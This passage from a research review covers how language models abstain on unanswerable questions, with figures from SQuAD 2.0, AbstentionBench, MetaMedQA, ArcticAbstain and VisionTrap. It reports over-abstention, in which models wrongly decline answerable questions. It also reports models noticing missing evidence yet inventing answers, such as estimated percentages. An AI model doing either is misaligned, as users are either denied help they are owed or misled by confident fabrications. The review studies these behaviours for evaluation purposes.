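Two pairs are a small sample, and results for other models in the same study suggest that reasoning training doesn't always lower recall this much. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 has the same recall as Llama 3.3 70B, although there is no version of o1 without reasoning training to compare it with. The last stage of Tülu's training, which rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, lowered average recall by only 1 or 2 points.

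However, Tsvilodub and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger comparison of reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The ordinary versions did better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions did worse at abstaining, even though the instructions included a warning that information might be missing.

Reasoning models often detect that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the models' reasoning than in their final answers. When they let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its recall stayed the same on one mathematics dataset and fell on another. Tsvilodub and colleagues report that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information. Much of the rest may have been unnecessary, and it gave the models more chances to invent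 the missing fact.

All the reasoning models in that study were also worse than people at abstaining, but the test favoured the people. The people first saw examples of both kinds of question and then chose between two labelled buttons, whereas the models had to write a response that another model would classify as an abstention. The people also saw only 24 different questions, which the researchers had picked partly because they sounded natural, while the models were given 500 from each benchmark.

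### Training models to abstain

Some early attempts to train models to abstain had disappointing results. Joren and colleagues trained two small models on 2,000 questions each, with a fifth of the answers replaced by "I don't know". In one version, where they replaced answers only if the context was insufficient, Llama 3.1 8B's abstention rate on MuSiQue test questions fell from 54% before training to 39% afterwards. Its correct answers rose from 20% to 25%, but its wrong answers rose from 27% to 36%. The model had apparently learned from the other four-fifths of the examples to answer more often.

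Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses it generates itself, has worked better than only training it to imitate example answers. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on TimeQA, a dataset of questions about what was true at a particular date, each with a supplied text. Imitation made models overconfident. Adding reinforcement learning improved their recognition of unanswerable questions by 20% over imitation alone, though some overconfidence remained.

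The reward may be partly responsible. It gives up to 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a correct "No Answer" and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of finding the answer if there is one. Ignoring partial credit, it earns more by answering unless the question is more than 64% likely to be unanswerable. Under SQuAD 2.0's rule, the cut-off is 47%. The reward therefore trains a model to answer many questions that it should leave unanswered in a SQuAD-style test.

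Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, rewarding correct final responses and penalising any reasoning that continued after the model had worked out whether information was missing. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models largely kept their ability to answer. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the gain could be smaller on other material.

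A single training question can be enough. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, used a problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. It gives the rate after the sixteenth minute but leaves out the initial rate. Their method has three steps:

1. The model writes 32 responses to the problem without any instruction to abstain.
2. A frozen copy of the same model, which does have an instruction to abstain if the question is unanswerable, assigns probabilities to each next word of those responses.
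3. Training moves the model's own probabilities towards those of the copy.

After ten rounds, they tested the models on 744 problems in mathematics, history and science. The figures are percentages of correct responses.

| Model | Answerable, before | Answerable, after | Unanswerable, before | Unanswerable, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.7 | 83.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.6 | 87.1 | 47.0 | 86.1 |
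| Qwen3-8B | 92.1 | 89.1 | 47.8 | 85.9 |

Training raised Qwen3-4B's score by 39.1 points on unanswerable problems and lowered it by 3.5 points on answerable ones. If each correct response counts equally, the training raises the total score whenever more than about 8% of the problems are unanswerable.

The improvement depended on leaving the rate out of the problem. When Li and Gu put it back and repeated the training, the model got only 45.8% of the unanswerable problems right, slightly fewer than before training. The choice of problem also mattered, since training on two intricate puzzles with missing information produced almost no gain. Because the method adds no new facts, the results suggest that these models could already detect missing information and only needed to learn to act on it.

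This weakens any claim that reasoning models can't learn to abstain, but it doesn't show how they would handle long documents. Most of the test problems are only a few sentences long and leave out a fact needed for the answer. A model that reads a forty-page report also has to make sure it hasn't overlooked the answer.

### Answering from insufficient context

Joren and colleagues used their automatic rater to separate questions with sufficient context from those without, then gave them to Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 27B. When the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, especially on questions that take several steps. Claude abstained more often than Gemini and GPT-4o but gave fewer correct answers.

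Adding retrieved text made the models less likely to abstain. Gemini abstained on every question without the text but on only 18.6% with it. Claude's rate fell from 84.1% to 52% and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. These figures don't prove overconfidence, because models should abstain less if the text contains the answers. When Llama 3.1 8B received the text on MuSiQue, its abstentions fell by 22.8 points, while correct answers rose by 16.8 points and wrong answers by 6.0.

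More surprisingly, the leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues read examples and found several reasons:

- The model knew the answer from its training.
- The question had few possible answers. A guess about whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year has an even chance of being right.
- The context supplied part of the answer and the model's memory supplied the rest. One question asks for the *Married... with Children* role of an actress who starred in *Claudine's Return*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their television roles.
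- The question was ambiguous, and the model guessed the intended meaning.
- The rater had wrongly labelled the context insufficient, or the grader had wrongly accepted the answer.

Memory alone can't explain the result, because many correct answers remained after the researchers excluded questions that the models could answer without any text.

More recent models also answer when they haven't found the evidence. Wu and colleagues describe a test in which systems built on the model Kimi-K3 had to find the percentage of kidney transplant patients who were male. The answer, 57%, was on a page that a single search didn't return. One system reported that the pages it had found didn't give the figure, but estimated 60%. Another found a summary page and answered 55%, the percentage of all patients who were male. Abstaining would have been more useful than either answer, because both are close enough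 to the truth to look reliable.

In the same study, when systems built on Gemini-3.5-Flash never retrieved the page marked as evidence for a question in one benchmark, they answered correctly 23% to 32% of the time. Some may have found the answer on another page, so this range isn't directly comparable with the 35% to 62%.

A system that abstained whenever a rater found the context insufficient would lose all of these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the rater's verdict with the model's own confidence estimate, and the system abstained when the combined score was low. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions it answered by 2% to 10%, depending on the model and dataset. In some cases, such as Gemma on MuSiQue, the combined score did no better than confidence alone.

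### Correct answers from memory

SQuAD 2.0 gives no credit for a correct answer that the text doesn't support, which can greatly change how models compare.

Suppose two models each face 100 questions with insufficient context.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 30 |
| Abstentions | 30 | 60 |

Model B's abstention recall is twice model A's (60% against 30%). But each model misleads the user 30 times, and A gives four times as many correct answers as B. If correct answers counted as successes as well as abstentions, both models would score 70.

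Counting A's 40 correct answers as errors makes sense for some uses. A lawyer who asks what a contract says about late payment doesn't want the usual terms of such contracts, even if they happen to match. The model's memory may be out of date, and a model that guesses correctly on one question can guess wrong on the next.

For a general search assistant, though, penalising correct answers would train it to withhold things it knows.

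A correct answer from memory should count as an error if the instructions restricted the model to the text. Otherwise, researchers should report it as a separate category. They can identify many such answers by asking the model the same questions without the text. This check misses answers that combine memory with a clue from the text. It also counts lucky guesses as memory, so yes/no questions, which are easy to guess, need separate treatment.

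Benchmark designers can also avoid the problem by choosing questions that models are unlikely to answer correctly from their training data alone. Kirichenko and colleagues left Natural Questions out of AbstentionBench because they found that many of its queries could be answered without the context. Questions about private or recent documents are safer, though recent documents become less useful once new models have been trained on them.

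### A ranking that depends on the unanswerable questions

Leaving out the unanswerable questions can change which system looks better. Wu and colleagues compared several ways of searching long documents, including their own system, TAEC. Their main tables use the 847 answerable questions in MMLongBench-Doc, but they also give results for all 1,091. The table shows the percentage of correct responses for six systems, all built on Gemini-3.5-Flash. The percentages for the 244 unanswerable questions are calculated from the other two columns.

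| System | 847 answerable | 244 unanswerable | All 1,091 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAEC | 50.1 | 36 | 46.9 |
| M3RAG | 47.6 | 17 | 40.7 |
| DAG agent | 44.5 | 50 | 45.7 |
| ReAct | 42.4 | 2 | 33.3 |
| Single search | 40.1 | 25 | 36.8 |
| ViDoRAG | 31.5 | 16 | 28.0 |

M3RAG beats the DAG agent by 3.1 points on the answerable questions and loses to it by 5.0 on the full set. ReAct and the single search also change places. (M3RAG here is the researchers' own adaptation, because its developers released no code.)

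The same model responded correctly to between 2% and 50% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the software around it. A model's abstention rate in one system is therefore a poor guide to its rate in another. Some of the errors behind ReAct's 2% may be blank responses rather than made-up answers, since the researchers count a blank response as incorrect even when the question is unanswerable.

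The DAG agent is TAEC without the components that choose which evidence the model sees. Adding them raised the score on answerable questions by 5.6 points but lowered it on unanswerable ones by about 14, so the overall gain was only 1.2 points. The score on unanswerable questions fell by about 12 points with GPT-5.6-Sol and about 6 with GPT-4o-mini, but rose slightly with Kimi-K3. The drops may occur because a model is more likely to treat better-chosen pages as containing the answer.

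Including the unanswerable questions matters less in some of the other comparisons. With GPT-5.6-Sol, M3RAG leads TAEC by 1.7 points on the answerable questions (44.3 to 42.6). Its lead grows to 4.2 points on the full set because it handles more of the unanswerable questions correctly (44.3% against 31.4%). With GPT-4o-mini, M3RAG leads by 1.0 point on the answerable questions and TAEC leads by 1.1 on the full set, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

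GPT-4o-mini's results also show why a high abstention rate can mislead. In TAEC, it responded correctly to about 51% of the unanswerable questions, more than any of the three newer models, but to only 17.7% of the answerable ones. A model that rarely finds an answer has many chances to abstain, which is the correct response to an unanswerable question.

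## What happens when the model is told it may decline

Annotators could always mark a question as unanswerable, but a language model works only from its prompt, which contains the question, the context and any instructions. Prompts differ in how they present the option to abstain.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| No mention | "Answer the question", followed by the passage |
| General instruction | "If it cannot be answered based on the passage, reply 'unanswerable'" |
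| Listed choice | "I don't know" is one of the options in a multiple-choice question |
| Warning | "Some of these questions have no correct answer" |

A general instruction covers what the model should do if the answer is missing, while a warning adds that some answers will be missing. A prompt can also combine methods, for example by listing "I don't know" as a choice and adding a warning.

### Adding an instruction to a reading test

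In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested three models, now old, on SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue with two prompts. One prompt only asked for an answer. The other also told the model to reply "unanswerable" (or "N/A" for MuSiQue) if there was no answer.

Each cell in the table gives the score without the instruction, then with it. "Detection" is F1 over abstentions, where an abstention is correct if the question is unanswerable. "Answering" is the average word-level F1 on answerable questions.

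| Model | Measure | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11B) | Detection | 37.3 → 91.5 | 5.7 → 85.6 | 8.2 → 74.7 |
| | Answering | 94.3 → 92.3 | 80.0 → 68.2 | 78.4 → 72.9 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | Detection | 46.3 → 92.3 | 13.8 → 83.9 | 6.8 → 67.3 |
| | Answering | 94.7 → 93.2 | 71.2 → 67.0 | 70.1 → 63.6 |
| OPT-IML (30B) | Detection | 43.9 → 85.4 | 21.8 → 85.3 | 17.1 → 54.1 |
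| | Answering | 93.2 → 84.9 | 78.9 → 63.0 | 67.9 → 63.3 |

The instruction raised detection by 37 to 80 points and lowered answering by 2 to 16 points, presumably because it also led to abstentions on answerable questions. Judging from its total scores on Natural Questions, Flan-T5 abstained on about 3% of unanswerable questions without the instruction and 81% with it. At those rates, the instruction improves the total score when more than about 13% of the questions are unanswerable. In this test 69% were, so the total rose from 27.0 to 77.0.

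The wording of the instruction also matters. Slobodkin and colleagues tried three versions on 400 separate questions from each dataset. "If you don't know the answer, reply 'IDK'" gave the lowest total score for every model on every dataset. Flan-T5 scored 67.2 on SQuAD 2.0 with this version, compared with 89.4 with the version about whether the passage answers the question. One possible reason is that "you don't know" refers to the model's knowledge, which may include the answer even if the passage doesn't. But the required reply changed too, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

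Worked examples in the prompt can raise or lower a model's detection of unanswerable questions. With two answerable examples and no instruction, Flan-T5's detection F1 on MuSiQue was 13.6. Replacing one of them with an unanswerable example raised it to 51.3, but keeping both answerable examples and adding the instruction raised it to 74.2. For OPT-IML on SQuAD 2.0, adding two answerable examples to a prompt with no instruction lowered detection from 43.9 to 10.0. The examples may have led the model to treat every question as answerable.

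For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) describing when a model should abstain. The prompt made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often without a significant loss of precision. The researchers consider it useful in practice but doubt that it fixes the models' poor reasoning about uncertainty.

False abstentions can still increase when precision is stable. Suppose a test has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and a prompt raises the share of unanswerable questions the model declines from 50% to 80% and the share of answerable ones from 5% to 8%. Precision is 91% in both cases, but the model now wrongly declines 60% more answerable questions.

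### Willingness to abstain and detection of missing answers

To abstain well, a model must detect that the answer is missing and then return the null answer. Telling a model it may decline can make it return the null answer more often, which raises the abstention rate on unanswerable questions even if the model is no better at detecting them.

Suppose model A abstains on 5% of answerable questions and 10% of unanswerable ones, while model B abstains on 60% and 65%. B's abstention recall is 6.5 times A's, but a program that abstained on a random 60% of questions would do nearly as well as B on the unanswerable ones.

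SQuAD 2.0's total score doesn't distinguish the two models either. If the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and both models were right whenever they answered an answerable one, both would score 52.5%.

The gap between the two rates is 5 points for both models, but equal gaps don't always mean equal detection. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's sensitivity from their readiness to say yes, has a measure called *d′*:

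*d′* = *z*(abstention rate on unanswerable questions) − *z*(abstention rate on answerable questions),

where *z*(*x*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *x* of the area to its left. A value of 0 means that the model abstains equally often on both kinds. Here *d′* is 0.36 for A and 0.13 for B, so A is slightly better at telling the questions apart, though both are poor. The measure assumes that the model's evidence for each kind of question follows a bell curve of the same width. It is also unreliable when either rate is close to 0% or 100%, because a few responses can change it a lot.

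Slobodkin and colleagues found signs that their models could detect unanswerable questions even when the prompt didn't say they could decline. They trained a simple classifier on 800 labelled examples to predict whether a question was answerable. Its input was the model's internal activity as it generated the first token (a word or part of a word) of its reply. On Natural Questions, without the instruction that it could decline, Flan-T5's replies had a detection F1 of 5.7, while the classifier scored 86.1. With the instruction, the replies reached 85.6 and the classifier 86.2. The instruction therefore greatly changed the model's replies but hardly changed how well its internal activity distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions.

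The classifier might have learned clues from how the researchers chose the unanswerable paragraphs, rather than anything general about missing answers. Classifiers trained on one dataset also worked on the others, though less well, which makes that explanation less likely. When Slobodkin and colleagues altered Flan-UL2's activity on SQuAD 2.0 to remove the information the classifier used, the model's detection of unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, which suggests that the model was using at least some of that information.

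### "I don't know" as a listed choice

Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, built a set of 2,900 multiple-choice questions without supplied texts. Each has five options, including "I Don't Know/None of the above", which is the right choice in half of the questions because a wrong answer replaces the correct one.

They first tested "I Don't Know/None of the above" as a listed choice, then added a clause about the serious consequences of mistakes. The clause told the model to pick that choice if it had "the slightest suspicion" that it didn't know the answer, or if it thought the answer wasn't listed. The table shows results for two models on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The abstention rates on answerable questions and the values of *d′* are calculated from the published figures.

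| | GPT-4 Turbo, choice only | GPT-4 Turbo, with clause | Mistral 7B, choice only | Mistral 7B, with clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct | 77.0% | 75.0% | 46.6% | 26.6% |
| Answerable: abstained | 2.4% | 3.2% | 9.2% | 57.0% |
| Unanswerable: abstained | 26.0% | 38.6% | 18.6% | 71.4% |
| *d′* | 1.33 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

When the models were told they could decline, Mistral abstained on far more unanswerable questions than GPT-4 Turbo did, but it was no better than before at telling them apart from answerable ones. It abstained more often on both kinds, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell by 20 points. GPT-4 Turbo gained 12.6 points on unanswerable questions and lost only 2 on answerable ones.

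A more dramatic clause, in which the user would be "imprisoned and fined" for mistakes, raised GPT-4 Turbo's abstention rate on unanswerable questions to 44.2%, but Mistral's was only 30%, less than half its rate with the milder clause. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble following the longer text. Combining the milder clause with a request for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4 Turbo's rate more, to 59.0%, with 79.2% accuracy on answerable questions.

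These results don't show how much the listed choice itself contributed, because every version of the prompt included it.

### MetaMedQA, with and without a warning

*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduced MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 medical exam questions with no accompanying texts. Each question has four medical answers plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". The last choice is correct for 162 questions, 100 of which are about an organ that doesn't exist.

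In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) gave these 162 questions to GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, in September 2026. It chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for 14 of them (8.6%). It was right on 94.6% of questions with a correct medical answer.

An earlier model, GPT-4o, chose "I don't know" for 6 of the 162 questions (3.7%) with Griot and colleagues' basic prompt, and for 72 to 84 (44.4% to 51.8%) with prompts warning that some questions might be unanswerable. The model should have abstained on all 162, so these figures don't show how much of the increase came from better detection of unanswerable questions.

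Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho didn't test GPT-6 Sol with a warning, so its 8.6% is not evidence that newer models are worse at this. The closest comparison is GPT-4o's 3.7%, although the two tests used different prompts. GPT-6 Sol's prompt was "Which option is the correct answer to this question?", which could suggest that one of the medical answers must be right.

GPT-6 Sol's result also depends on what counts as an abstention. It chose "None of the above" for another 30 of the 162 questions, including 28 about the fictional organ. That is reasonable if no listed statement about a nonexistent organ can be true. Counting both choices raises its abstention rate to 27% and reverses the comparison between reasoning settings. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know" 7 times instead of 14, but its total for both choices was 70 instead of 44.

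GPT-6 Sol selected "None of the above" for 73.9% of the 115 questions where it was the correct choice. It could therefore often reject a list of wrong answers, even though it seldom chose "I don't know". This result fits the argument in *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) that recognising a missing answer and recognising an unanswerable question may be separate abilities.

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also used PubMedQA, where the model answers a research question from a medical paper's abstract with the conclusions removed. The listed choices were "yes", "no" and "maybe", with "maybe" defined as inconclusive or mixed evidence. GPT-6 Sol chose "maybe" for only 14 of the 55 questions where it was correct. Inconclusive evidence is different from a missing answer, but the result shows that a model can underuse a cautious choice even when it has a source text and the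 choice is clearly defined.

### Removing the answer in ArcticAbstain

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ArcticAbstain, which directly tests whether models notice that an answer is missing. It has 194 questions based on Arctic research papers, which the models don't see. Each question has two versions. In one, the choices are the correct answer, three wrong answers and "I abstain from answering". In the other, a fourth wrong answer replaces the correct one. Eight models, all set to high reasoning effort, answered each version three times.

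| Model | Abstained, answer present | Abstained, answer removed | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 (5.7 to 16.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 (−1.7 to 6.9) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 (0.9 to 11.6) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 (5.7 to 16.1) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 (0.6 to 7.4) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 (−0.1 to 5.4) |
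| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 (0.3 to 4.0) |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 (0.3 to 3.3) |

Abstention rates with the answer present ranged from 0% to 63%, but removing the answer raised them by only 5 percentage points on average. After correcting for testing eight models, Wilcox and colleagues found clear evidence of an increase only for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Sonnet 5's abstention rate rose by less than Gemini 3.8 Flash's, although the middle column alone could suggest that Sonnet was much better at noticing missing answers.

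Astra's 63% abstention rate isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that can't identify the correct answer has good reason to abstain even if that answer is in the list. The published totals imply that when the answer was present and Astra answered, it was right about 92% of the time. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol almost always answered and was right about 58% of the time. By abstaining, Astra avoided many errors, but it also gave fewer correct answers than Sol (about 34% of the questions, against 58%).

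Even so, Astra chose a wrong answer for 26% of the questions after the correct option was removed, compared with the 37% it answered when that option was present. If these were mostly the same questions, Astra could often pick the correct answer from a list, but chose another option instead of declining when the correct one was missing.

The small changes may partly reflect how hard the questions are, because a model that doesn't know the answer can't notice that it has been removed. In a reading test, the model can check the text, so the 5-point average may not apply there. Wilcox and colleagues also used only one prompt and relied on automatic checks, with no expert review. If some of the replacement answers are defensible, choosing them would not be a mistake.

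### Listing answers can reduce abstention

A list of choices also gives a model several answers to guess from. *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,500 unanswerable questions, such as what a mechanical horse consumes, about 300 images of impossible or fictional things. Both versions of the prompt told the model to return the number 5 if the answer was uncertain. One version also listed four answers, all wrong. The table shows the abstention rate averaged over the three types of image.

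| Model | Four answers listed | No answers listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 59% |
| LLaVA 7B | 2% | 97% |

All four models abstained less when they had a list of answers. The listed answers may work like the plausible answers in SQuAD 2.0, by giving the model something of the right type to choose.

The prompt's format may explain part of the difference. As printed, the version without listed answers still asks for an "option number", and the only number it offers is 5. A model that follows the format literally would therefore answer 5 and appear to abstain.

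LLaVA's results fit this explanation. Without listed answers, it abstained on 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 97.2% of 1,000 answerable questions about other images. Its *d′* is slightly below zero, so its near-perfect abstention recall is not evidence that it can detect unanswerable questions. Gemini abstained on about 60% of the unanswerable questions, the lowest rate of the four, but on 15% of the answerable ones, so it was much better than LLaVA at telling them apart.

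Both versions in VisionTrap offered the number 5 but listed different other answers, so the comparison doesn't show that listing "I don't know" reduces abstention. To measure that effect, researchers would have to keep the other answers the same and test the questions with and without "I don't know".

### What a benchmark report should state about its prompt

A benchmark report should print the full prompt, including any system prompt, worked examples and required answer format. "We allowed the model to abstain" is not enough, since it could describe every prompt in these experiments that mentions abstaining. The report should also state how many of the worked examples were unanswerable.

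If the researchers tried several wordings of the instruction, they should list them and say how they chose one. Choosing the wording that scores best on the test itself would make the model look better than it is. Slobodkin and colleagues chose theirs using separate questions.

For every prompt, the report should give separate abstention rates for answerable and unanswerable questions, along with accuracy on the answerable ones. It should also give separate counts for "None of the above" and "I don't know" if both are available.

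The main result for a reading benchmark should come from a prompt with a general instruction based on the benchmark's own rule, such as "Reply 'unanswerable' if the passage does not answer the question." Annotators worked from that rule, so it is fair to give it to the model. A prompt that doesn't mention abstaining is a useful second test, because many users won't think to add such an instruction.

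Warning a model that some questions have no answer is appropriate if its score will be compared with that of people who were also warned, as they were in SQuAD 2.0's human test. Evaluators should report whether the warning revealed the share of unanswerable questions, because a model told that half have no answer can abstain more often without reading any better. The prompt should also state any penalty for wrong answers.

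None of these studies gave the same questions to the same models under all four conditions, so it is hard to say whether a warning adds much to a clear instruction. A study that did so could detect effects as large as those Slobodkin and colleagues found with a few hundred matched pairs, but it would need more to detect a 5-point change like the average in ArcticAbstain.
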